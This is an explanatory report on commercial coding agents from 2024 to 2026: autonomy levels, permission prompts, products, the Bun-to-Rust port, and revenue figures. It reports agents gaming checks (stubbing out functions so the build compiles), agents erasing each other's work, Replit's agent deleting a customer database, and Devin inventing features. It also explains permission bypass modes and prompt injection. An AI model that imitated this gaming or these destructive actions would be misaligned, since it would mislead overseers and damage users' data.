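# Commercial coding and computer-use agents, 2024–2026: sales, autonomy and the return of human checkpoints

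## What an agent product is and how much it may do unasked

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal. The model is the same kind that powers a chatbot, and the tools let it run commands, edit files, click through a website or send a message. Between 2024 and late 2026, AI companies built three kinds of agent product: coding agents, which change software; agents that operate a browser or a desktop; and platforms that companies use to run and supervise their own agents. This report covers what the AI companies sold, how much freedom buyers gave these products, and why buyers took some of that freedom back.

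The word "agent" has no agreed definition, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how customers use its models. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model carries them out. In an agent, the model chooses the next step. A customer-service program that always looks up the order, then sorts the complaint, then drafts a reply follows a workflow. If the model chooses which of these to do and when to stop, the program is an agent. Some customers use "agent" for both, so a company that reports having "deployed agents" may mean either.

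### The loop

Anthropic gives a worked example in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. A developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as intended.) The run takes four turns:

1. The model receives the instruction together with a list of its tools, and requests a command that runs the tests. Claude Code runs the command and returns the output: three failures.
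2. The model requests two files, the code and its tests, and receives their contents.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a one-line report and requests nothing more, which ends the loop.

Each request is a tool call, and this run has five. The model produces only text, some of it in a fixed format that stands for an action, and a surrounding program acts on the files. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, calls this program the harness. The harness finds the tool call in the model's output, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Since every action passes through the harness, a product can also pause there and ask a person for permission. The study's outline of the loop includes this pause as an optional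 step.

The model can correct itself because it sees the result of each tool call. If the first edit had left one test failing, the model would have started its next turn from that failure. A larger job, such as reorganising a whole module, can take dozens of tool calls chained in this way.

The stopping condition is the weaker part, because the loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, so in effect the model's own output determines when the work counts as complete. Passing tests are decent evidence that it is complete, but loosening the tests would also have made them pass. In 2024, Anthropic recommended coding agents partly because tests can verify their output, but still called human review crucial for deciding whether a solution suits the wider system. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the amount spent. A cap of two turns would have ended the run above before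 the edit. Without a cap, an open-ended request to improve a codebase can run for a long time.

Earlier coding assistants had no such loop. When GitHub (2021) introduced Copilot, the product suggested whole lines or functions as the developer typed. It did not run them, and Visual Studio Magazine (2021) quoted the project's site as warning that the suggested code "may not even compile or run". Chat assistants could discuss a bug at greater length, but the developer still had to paste in the error message, copy out the answer, run the tests and come back with the next error. Because the developer did the harness's job, the assistant took no actions of its own.

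### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades, from a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use now (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Vendors have since added a second model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, which has no separate level on that scale. The scale below includes this arrangement and shows the same bug fix at each level.

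1. The agent suggests and the person acts. It proposes a corrected line for auth.ts. The developer pastes it in and runs the tests.
2. The agent asks before each action. It requests the test run and waits for a yes, then requests the edit and waits again. Products usually exempt harmless steps. In Claude Code's Manual mode, reading files inside the project needs no permission, so the five tool calls above would produce about three prompts.
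3. The agent works alone and a person reviews a plan or the finished result. Either the developer approves a description of the fix before any code changes, or the developer comes back later to a pull request, a proposed set of changes that awaits review before it joins the main code.
4. The agent acts alone while an automated check can block it. The tests run, the edit goes in, and the developer sees no prompt. If the agent then tries to overwrite the shared history of the code, the check refuses and the agent has to find another route.
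5. The agent runs unattended with no check on single actions. Whatever command the model requests runs at once.

Claude Code's Manual, plan, auto and bypass modes correspond roughly to levels 2 to 5. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar settings. The customer can send approval prompts to the user or to a reviewer agent, or turn them off and grant full access.

Different authors number autonomy levels differently. Feng and colleagues put an agent that waits for approval of every suggestion at their lowest level, whereas it is at level 2 on the scale used here. Another scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), uses the word "agent" only for its top level, full autonomy, although the survey notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

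Levels 4 and 5 both have exceptions. Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode blocks by default includes disabling a test that guards a login, which is the shortcut one would worry about in auth.ts. But ordinary edits inside the project folder skip the check, so the rule presumably applies only when the change goes through a command, such as a commit. Bypass mode still prompts before a few drastic deletions, such as wiping the user's home directory, but a customer can remove that prompt too by setting the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. Anthropic advises customers to use bypass mode only in isolated environments and warns that it gives no protection against prompt injection, in which someone tries to divert the agent from its task by hiding instructions in content it reads.

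### Permission prompts and human checkpoints

A human checkpoint is any point at which work cannot proceed until a person approves it. A permission prompt, where the user allows or refuses one action before it runs, is a very small checkpoint, and the approval of a plan or a pull request is a larger one.

The size of a request determines what the person can judge. A developer asked to approve running the tests learns almost nothing about whether the fix is right, and gives the hundredth request of the day less thought than the first. The programmer Simon Willison calls this confirmation fatigue, and does not expect people to behave safely when they must click "OK" every few steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans they saw, which fits his view. However, Anthropic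 published those numbers to justify replacing the prompts, and users would also approve most prompts if nearly all the commands were harmless, as Anthropic grants that most probably were. The gap between prompts and plans is harder to dismiss, although people may reject a plan simply because they want a different design.

A single job can pass through several levels of autonomy. When a developer approves a plan in Claude Code, the session leaves plan mode, and the first option offered is to make the edits in auto mode. Companies also let agents run without checkpoints and review the work at the end. Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic describes, leaves research agents running overnight in auto mode and reviews their pull requests in the morning. Such a review can keep bad code out of the main branch, but it can't stop a command that deletes a database during the night.

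### What the model can do, what the product permits, what the customer switches on

Claims about how autonomous an agent is often mix up three facts. One is the model's capability, which researchers estimate by giving it tasks in a test environment, usually with nobody there to approve its actions. Capability limits how much autonomy is useful but does not determine how much the agent has. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, so a strong model that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a program that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised.

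The product's permissions depend on the harness. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that a user's written instructions affect only what the model tries to do. If a developer tells the agent not to push code to the shared repository, the checking model in auto mode treats the instruction as a reason to block a push, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation every time. In a long session, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary to save space, and the prohibition is lost if the summary omits it. A deny rule in the settings file does not depend on the conversation, and Anthropic recommends one wherever the user needs a guarantee.

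Whether an agent must ask before acting is also separate from what it can access. Codex has one setting for when the agent must ask and another for the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. An agent that never asks but can write to only one folder may do less harm than one that asks constantly on a machine full of working passwords, especially if the user has stopped reading the requests.

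Within those limits, a developer chooses a mode for the session, but the customer's administrator may disagree and can remove modes from the choice. Anthropic lets administrators disable both auto mode and bypass mode. OpenAI's account of how its own staff use Codex shows a configuration that allows only the restricted sandboxes, so individual engineers cannot choose full access.

Many people never choose a setting, so the vendor's default applies. In February 2026 Claude Code still asked for approval of each action unless the user had changed the settings. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and later versions start that way on every plan, except for organisations under its health-privacy configuration. A developer who had never opened the settings went from level 2 to level 4, and the change required no new model. This is why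 Anthropic describes autonomy as a joint product of the model, the user and the software, which tests of the model alone cannot measure.

### Run rate and weekly users

Most public figures about these products come from the vendors, and two kinds recur. One is the revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A product that earns $100 million in one month has a run rate of $1.2 billion, even if it earned nothing the month before and loses half its customers the month after. The run rate can therefore be far higher than the revenue the company booked over the past twelve months.

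Weekly active users are the people who used a product at least once in a week, as its vendor counts them. A developer who asked one question counts the same as one who kept several agents busy all week. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this figure does not show whether they spent that time approving commands or left the agent to work.

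Revenue also doesn't measure how much work customers hand over to agents. A subscription costs the same whether the subscriber delegates a week's work or none. Usage-based charges follow the amount of text the model reads and writes, which depends far more on the task than on who approved the steps. In Anthropic's documentation, a sample program that fixes failing tests reports a cost of about three cents. That cost would be much the same whether or not a developer had approved each tool call. Measuring delegation requires data on how often customers turned off approval prompts, how long agents ran before somebody stepped in, and whether anyone read the result before it went into use.

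## Coding agents: the products and how they work

Every coding agent runs the same loop of tool calls and results, but the products differ in where the harness runs, which affects how much work a developer hands over at once and what the agent returns. By 2025 vendors sold four forms: an agent inside a code editor, an agent in a terminal (the text window where developers type commands), an agent on the vendor's servers that returns a pull request, and an app builder for people who do not program.

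### On the developer's machine

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. The developer types a request next to the open files, the agent edits them on the developer's own computer, and the editor marks the changed lines for the developer to keep or discard. Robbes and colleagues summarise two studies of developers who worked this way. In one, which observed 19 people, those who handed Cursor a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it into parts. In the other, from early 2025, developers accepted only 44% of the code the agent produced and became 19% less productive, though they believed they had become more productive. Agents have improved a lot since, so the productivity result is dated, but the acceptance rate still gives some idea of how much inspection this way of working requires. Cursor used this way is at level 2 on the scale of autonomy, since the developer judges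 each edit.

A terminal agent has no built-in editor. The developer starts it in a project folder and describes the job, and it runs commands on that machine with access to whatever the developer's account can reach. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement of February 2025, described a tool that could search code, edit files, run tests and commit the result (record it in the project's history) while "keeping you in the loop at every step". This is level 2 again, but with larger jobs. Anthropic claimed that in early testing Claude Code had finished tasks in a single pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more. These were selected successes and don't show how often the tool failed. Anthropic engineer Erik Schluntz explained in DevClass' *Anthropic previews Claude Code* that most of the company's engineers ran it next to an editor such as Cursor, so at first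 the two forms competed less than one might expect.

OpenAI's terminal agent, Codex CLI, looked similar. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, saw it as OpenAI's version of Claude Code, except that OpenAI published the source code. It had three settings. Under the default, Suggest, the agent could read any file in the project but needed approval for every edit and for any command that did more than read. Auto Edit let it change files without asking. Full Auto removed the approval prompts but cut the agent off from the network and confined it to one folder. Codex CLI therefore ran at level 2 by default, while Full Auto came close to level 5 inside a sandbox.

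### On the vendor's servers

With a cloud agent, the developer assigns a job and leaves. Devin, made by the start-up Cognition, gets most of its assignments through the workplace chat program Slack. A developer who sees a bug report in a thread tags @devin there, and Devin starts work on a separate machine with its own command line, code editor and browser. When it finishes, it sends a message and the developer reviews its pull request. If the developer leaves comments, Devin revises the code. In *Devin is now generally available* (2024), Cognition advised customers to assign tasks they already knew how to do, explain how Devin could test its own work, and keep sessions under about three hours.

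OpenAI put its cloud agent, also called Codex, into the ChatGPT sidebar. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Codex Software Agent to Some ChatGPT Plans* explains that each task runs in a separate sandbox that already contains the customer's code repository. This separation lets a developer start several tasks at once without one disturbing another. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, reported that the agent takes 8 to 10 minutes and then returns a diff, a list of the lines it would add and remove. It also returns terminal logs and test results, so the reviewer can check whether it ran the tests it reported. Users could not give the agent internet access during a task until 3 June 2025, about two weeks after launch, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025).

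GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Google's Jules belong to the same group. On GitHub, a developer can assign an issue (a written bug report or request) to an agent's account as they would to a colleague, and the text of the issue becomes the task description. Robbes and colleagues cite a case where Copilot built a feature in eight commits while its user sent three follow-up requests through the pull request.

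All these products shipped at level 3, where a person reviews only the finished work. This default was fairly easy to defend, because a mistake in the sandbox could not affect the developer's laptop and software teams already reviewed each other's pull requests. However, the agent still needs passwords for any outside service it uses, and the sandbox can't limit what it does with that access.

### App builders

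Replit and Lovable sell to people who may never have written code. The customer describes an app in ordinary language, the product writes the code and runs it on the vendor's servers, and the customer gets a working app instead of a diff. In its February 2025 announcement, Anthropic named Replit as one of the companies that had built products on Claude. Replit used Claude to make web apps and dashboards from scratch.

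This is also nominally level 3, since the customer looks at the result. But a customer who can't read code can only click through the app, which won't show whether the login page protects the records behind it. The agent may also have access to a running app's live data, where a bad command does more damage than a bad diff. In 2025, for example, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database.

### Launches and prices

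Cognition was the first company to announce an agent of this kind. When *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented Devin, customers could only join a waiting list. Devin went on general sale nine months later, a few months before its rivals launched. The prices below are launch prices. Models read and write text as tokens, which are fragments of words, and vendors charge by the million tokens.

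| Date | Launch | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Cognition announces Devin | Early access by waiting list |
| 10 December 2024 | Devin on general sale | From $500 a month for a team, with no limit on users |
| February 2025 | Claude Code, research preview | Underlying model: $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written |
| 3 April 2025 | Devin 2.0 | From $20 a month, at $2.25 per unit of computing |
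| 16 April 2025 | Codex CLI | Free software; the user pays OpenAI for the model |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex in the cloud, research preview | Part of ChatGPT Pro ($200 a month), Business and Enterprise; part of Plus ($20) from 3 June |
| 2 February 2026 | Codex desktop app for Mac | Part of paid ChatGPT plans; free plans for a limited time |

Devin's entry price fell less than four months after the product went on general sale. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that adoption had stalled because the product was expensive, struggled with complex tasks and faced many new competitors. The old and new prices are not directly comparable. VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here* explains that $20 was a minimum, with a charge for the computing each job used, so a team that used Devin heavily could still face a large bill. By September 2026 there was a free plan, and individual plans cost $20 or $200 a month.

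OpenAI included Codex in some existing ChatGPT subscriptions. Newsquawk's *OpenAI launching research preview of Codex, a cloud-based software engineering agent* (2025) reported that subscribers would pay nothing extra for the first weeks, and that usage limits and paid options would follow. Developers on an eligible plan could therefore try a cloud agent without requesting a budget.

Nolan's *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (2026) attributes the February 2026 launch of the Codex desktop app to competition with Claude Code. The app was designed for developers running several agents at once. Each agent has its own conversation and its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code, so that agents do not overwrite each other's files. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* argued that the main difficulty had shifted from what agents could do to how people could direct and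 supervise many of them. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches Codex app for Mac to manage coding agents* (2026) reports that users could also set up automations for repetitive work, which run without anyone starting them.

By then the four forms had begun to merge. Cognition now sells Devin for the terminal and the desktop as well as the cloud, and users can give Codex a task in any of the three.

### Early trials of Devin, and what changed

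Devin's launch claim was based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Wu reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of the benchmark, up from 1.96% for the best earlier system that worked unaided. Devin still failed on about six problems in seven.

Customers who tried Devin on their own work had a similar experience. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a month of tests at the research lab Answer.AI. Devin succeeded at three of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the team judged the other three inconclusive. In one success, it copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, which took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's time. In one failure, Devin spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which does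 not support this, and made up features that did not exist. In another, a team member worked through Devin's versions of a feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

The team was most bothered that they could not predict which tasks would work, since tasks similar to the early successes also failed. They went back to tools such as Cursor, where the developer directs the work in small steps and notices mistakes early.

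Twenty tasks is a small sample, and several involved the lab's own unusual software. The team also scored the tasks informally, counting some research for a chat bot as a success although the accompanying code was not quite right. But a second trial had similar results. In *Testing Devin* (2024), a developer at Liquid AI spent $212 giving Devin ten tasks on the firm's chat application. Devin fully completed only the simplest task and partly completed another.

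Four months later the same developer was paying $500 a month to use Devin on personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) estimates that Devin was worth three to five interns to an engineer, and no more than about five because the engineer still had to finish the work. The developer did not consider Devin reliable, and wrote that AI agents still failed when complexity increased slightly. An unreliable agent can evidently be worth buying if the buyer can hand over many jobs at once and quickly discard the bad results.

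Cognition reported in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. It recommended Devin for jobs that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours and that have clear requirements and a checkable result, such as moving old code to a newer framework. It admitted that Devin did poorly with vague requirements and usually got worse if the user added instructions after it had started.

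An outside count from autumn 2026 is close to Cognition's. According to Amplifying's *Devin*, a page that tracks the agent's public work on GitHub, developers merged 58,822 of 83,590 pull requests over eight weeks, or 70.4%. This rate isn't comparable with Answer.AI's three successes in 20 tasks, because Answer.AI was testing what Devin could do, whereas customers in 2026 had had two years to learn which jobs to give it.

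A merge also doesn't prove that the code was right. In a sample of Devin's merged pull requests, Amplifying found that a second person had reviewed only 18.3%, although the share rose to 51.6% in repositories that belonged to companies or had some following. The count includes only formal reviews, so developers probably read some of the other changes before merging them. In a separate sample, half of the merges came within 23 minutes. The merge rate may have risen partly because people look less closely at the code.

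The change went further inside Cognition. In November 2025, the company said that Devin had made about a third of the commits to its web app. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (May 2026) claimed that Devin accounted for 89% of the code the company's engineers committed. The two figures cover different bodies of code, and Cognition has good reason to use its own product heavily.

### A large delegated job: porting Bun to Rust

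The largest well-documented job of this period is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, into the programming language Rust. Sumner (2026) describes it in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5. Claude Code also runs on Bun.

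Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and it kept crashing and leaking memory. Rust's compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimates that translating Bun into Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no fixes or new features during that time, so his team would never have done it. He started the translation on 3 May 2026 and merged it on 14 May.

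Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Agents then went through the codebase to establish which part of the program owned each piece of memory. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he set agents to work on the rest through about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that give tasks to many agents. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents worked in separate conversations because Sumner found that the agent that wrote the code was biased towards getting it accepted.

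The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. Agents sharing one copy of the code set aside or erased each other's unfinished work by running commands in Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands, then split the job across four worktrees (separate working copies of the code) with 16 agents each. At the peak, these 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at the end of this stage none of the code worked.

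Most of the remaining days went into making it work by fixing compiler errors and test failures. One reorganisation exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that agents worked through compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. The agent loop's stopping condition was too weak. Told to get the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but the program was useless. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

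The tests were harder to satisfy in this way. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so it ran unchanged against the Rust version, and on Linux it makes nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first full run on the build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Before merging, Sumner checked by hand that the tests ran and none had been skipped.

The pull request added a million lines, too many for him to read, so he read samples of Zig and Rust side by side and checked that the reviewing agents caught real differences. He watched the output for most of the 11 days, and when he found a fault he changed the workflow that had caused it instead of correcting the code himself. This is level 3 on a very large scale. One person approved the result, relying mainly on the tests and on other agents' reviews.

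The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team fixed. Some came from lines that look almost identical in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In Zig, an assertion (a line that checks an assumption) runs in every build of the program, but the Rust counterpart that the agents chose is left out of the release build that users get. One such line also did some necessary work, which was then skipped in the release build but not in debug builds. Elsewhere, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Both mistakes got past the reviewing agents and the test suite.

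The work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. That figure excludes Sumner's salary and all later work, including 11 rounds of automated security review. The Rust version is now in wide use through Claude Code, which has run on it since 17 June. Willison confirmed the switch in July when he found 563 Rust file names in his copy.

Other jobs of this size won't necessarily go the same way. Gergely names three conditions: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the work will turn out. A translation also has the advantage that the old program already defines the correct behaviour down to the smallest detail. A team building something new has to decide along the way what the program should do, and Cognition's own review lists handling vague requirements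 among Devin's weaknesses.

### Why coding sold first

Agents can check code by running it. Cognition's founders began with competitive programming problems, where a program either passes the tests or doesn't, and Turing Post calls code "the obvious domain" for this reason. An agent can use a compiler error or a failed test to decide what to try next, and producing one takes almost no effort. Without such a signal, an agent can make a mistake and carry on. At Answer.AI, Devin made a colour theme for a web page that looked fine until somebody changed the settings and saw that the theme did nothing.

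Mistakes in code are also easy to undo. Version control keeps every committed state of a project, and an agent's work can sit on a separate branch until a person merges it, so a bad attempt can be deleted with only the tokens wasted. Work that has not been committed is unprotected, which is why the agents on the Bun port could erase each other's work. Version control also cannot undo changes to a live database or recall a message that has already been sent.

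Buyers of coding agents could usually judge the work, too. A developer who assigns a bug to an agent can read the diff, and often could have written it. Cognition's advice to give Devin only tasks you know how to do yourself suits this kind of customer but would be of little use to a customer of Lovable. Vendors could also judge the work, since they employ programmers and could try the product on their own code every day. On the day it launched Claude Code, Anthropic described the product as indispensable to its own team. A company that sold an agent for tax lawyers would need tax lawyers to judge the output.

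### From code to office work

Very little in a coding agent is specific to code. A harness that can read files, run commands and write short programs can also sort a folder of invoices or turn a spreadsheet into a chart, and customers were using agents for such work before vendors had a product for it. Companies asked Devin in Slack for the previous day's sales by channel, a use Cognition called an unexpected strength. Anthropic developed Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, after people started using Claude Code for jobs outside software, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, a report in the Chinese financial press.

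According to Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an OpenAI update in April 2026 let Codex operate a computer in the background, gave it a browser, and added more than 90 plugins for other programs. In June, OpenAI released six plugins for particular jobs, including sales, data analysis and stock investment, each with its own applications and instructions. By then, about 20% of Codex users were office workers who did not develop software.

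On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent mode for office tasks, and moved the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop program. ChatGPT Work connects to Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint, calendars and customer databases. 董 reports that it shares a weekly allowance with Codex.

The conditions that helped coding agents sell are weaker in office work. An agent can't run a test suite to find out whether a market summary is fair, and a reader may have to repeat much of the research to check it. Shared documents keep earlier versions, but a sent email or a changed customer record can have consequences that restoring a file won't undo. Cognition found that even in software work, people had to review more when the result was hard to verify.

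## What coding agents earn and how many people use them

The firmest figures on what coding agents earn come from Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. Investors can sue a company that misstates its accounts in a prospectus, so these figures are better evidence than a run rate mentioned in an interview, but the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for the filing's accuracy. A bigger problem is that the accounts cover the whole company, and Claude Code is only one of its products.

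### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and more than a hundred times that in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. The October filing left third-quarter revenue blank, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), and the company added it a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

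| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | Loss of $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Loss of $8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million |

The third-quarter figures are from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the first-quarter loss is calculated from the half-year loss of $693 million. The $80.7 billion half-year loss reported in headlines was mostly an accounting charge on debt that lenders could convert into shares. The debt's recorded value rose as the shares became more valuable. Computing costs are a more useful measure of the business. They fell to 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What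 Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third. The company also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products was nearing saturation. The blogger thezvi instead blamed a weak run of models. Users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and some people claim that usage dips in the third quarter anyway. One quarter's accounts can't show which explanation is right, because saturation and a temporary loss of customers to a rival would look the same. But 47% growth in three months is still very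 fast, so saturation seems the less likely explanation.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives a run rate of about $68 billion, nearly twice the roughly $35 billion it booked over the twelve months to September.

Investors still wanted Anthropic's shares despite the slowdown. The company priced them at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). News reports gave different totals for the amount raised. The $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) matches the shares that Anthropic and its founders sold to the public, while the total of more than $107 billion also includes about $26 billion in private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft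 and Nvidia.

### How much of it is Claude Code

Anthropic does not report Claude Code's revenue separately. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the notes to the accounts divide revenue only by how customers pay. In the first half of 2026, usage-based charges brought in $13.06 billion and subscriptions $3.22 billion. Claude Code contributes to both, since a large company may pay for every token its developers use, while a freelance programmer's $20 plan covers both Claude Code and the chatbot. The third-quarter results in the November amendment are also for the company as a whole.

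The remaining figures are run rates, which Anthropic has sometimes announced. It put Claude Code's run rate at $1 billion when it bought Bun in December 2025, and at more than $2.5 billion when it announced a funding round in February 2026. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* repeats the February figure and calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth. The only later figure is an estimate from outside the company.

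| Date | Claude Code run rate | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Anthropic |
| July–August 2026 | $14–15 billion | An outside tracker's estimate |

If the estimate is right, Claude Code's revenue grew about sixfold in half a year, and the product accounted for roughly a fifth of Anthropic's sales that summer. That is plausible, but outsiders have to infer the figure from indirect signs because the company's accounts contain nothing to check it against. The last two rows should not be joined into a growth curve.

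A fifth would also understate how much Anthropic earns from coding. When Replit's app builder calls a Claude model, Replit pays Anthropic for the tokens, so Anthropic earns money from coding outside Claude Code. Adding the two companies' revenues to estimate the size of the whole market would count that money twice.

Anthropic disclosed that in the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise plan users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or less than about $1,500 a month. The summary above the 华尔街见闻 article wrongly applies the 20-fold figure to Claude Code users in general. Because the figure covers only the heaviest Claude Code users, it reveals little about a typical developer's spending.

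Anthropic's prospectus contains indirect evidence that its applications were spreading among big customers. More than half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both the company's developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, Financial Express reported, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Those applications include the chatbot and the office agent Cowork as well as Claude Code.

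### Codex's weekly users

Anthropic publishes revenue but hardly any user numbers. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's prospectus gives no daily or monthly users and no count of paying subscribers. OpenAI has done roughly the reverse with Codex, promoting its number of weekly users, which was about 600,000 in early 2026, 5 million in June, 10 million in July and 20 million in August.

The growth is real, but OpenAI's totals after the launch of ChatGPT Work on 9 July also include that product's users, such as someone who asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. The doubling between July and August therefore doesn't mean that twice as many developers were using Codex.

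Even before that, about a fifth of Codex's users did not develop software. Without them, roughly 4 million of the 5 million users in June might reasonably count as users of a coding agent. No one can make the same calculation for August unless OpenAI publishes separate figures for the two products.

Weekly users also aren't necessarily paying customers. Codex came with existing ChatGPT plans, so a person could be counted as a user without bringing OpenAI any additional revenue. A tool sold separately from the start would have had fewer users and perhaps more revenue.

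### Counts by outsiders

Coding agents often leave traces in the projects they work on, so researchers can measure their use without relying on vendors. Claude Code, for instance, lists itself as a co-author in commit messages unless the user turns this off. Many projects also contain an instruction file for agents with a recognisable name, such as CLAUDE.md. Robbes and colleagues searched for such traces in 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% had adopted a coding agent, when most of these products were only months old. They found adoption in mature projects and established organisations, and across many programming languages. Commits made with an agent's help were larger than those people wrote alone.

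The method misses any agent that leaves no trace. A developer who accepts Cursor's edits and commits them under her own name looks the same as one who wrote the code by hand. The method can also count a project that copied an instruction file from a template and never ran the agent. More importantly, the study doesn't measure how much work agents do, since a project counts as an adopter whether it has one commit with an agent's name on it or a thousand. The study also covers only public code, while the customers who pay Anthropic millions of dollars a year mostly keep theirs private.

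Jellyfish, which sells analysis tools to software teams, can see some of that private work. Inc. Russia (2026) summarised its report on 276,000 customers, presumably individual developers. Claude Code and other products built on Anthropic's models accounted for almost a third of the code changes that people in the sample submitted for review, more than any other group of tools. Spending on coding agents had risen tenfold since the start of the year, to about 2% of these companies' engineering spending.

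A person may have planned, corrected and tested a change that an agent helped with, and that person's salary is outside the 2% of the budget. The figures therefore don't show that 2% of the budget now produces a third of the code. They also don't show whether the extra code led to more finished software.

Codex appeared in Jellyfish's data only after OpenAI released Astra, when OpenAI was already reporting millions of Codex users. Most of those users may have worked outside the larger companies that buy Jellyfish's tools, or Jellyfish may have been slow to track the product. A Jellyfish manager thinks inertia keeps large companies with Anthropic, which signed them up earlier. These companies have written instruction files and built their routines around Anthropic's tools, and switching to a competitor means redoing much of that work.

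In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp provides company cards and expense software, so it can see which AI vendors its customers pay. It counts each business equally, regardless of how much the business spends. The count is only loose evidence about coding agents because it includes businesses that pay for any product from either company.

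### Paying by the token

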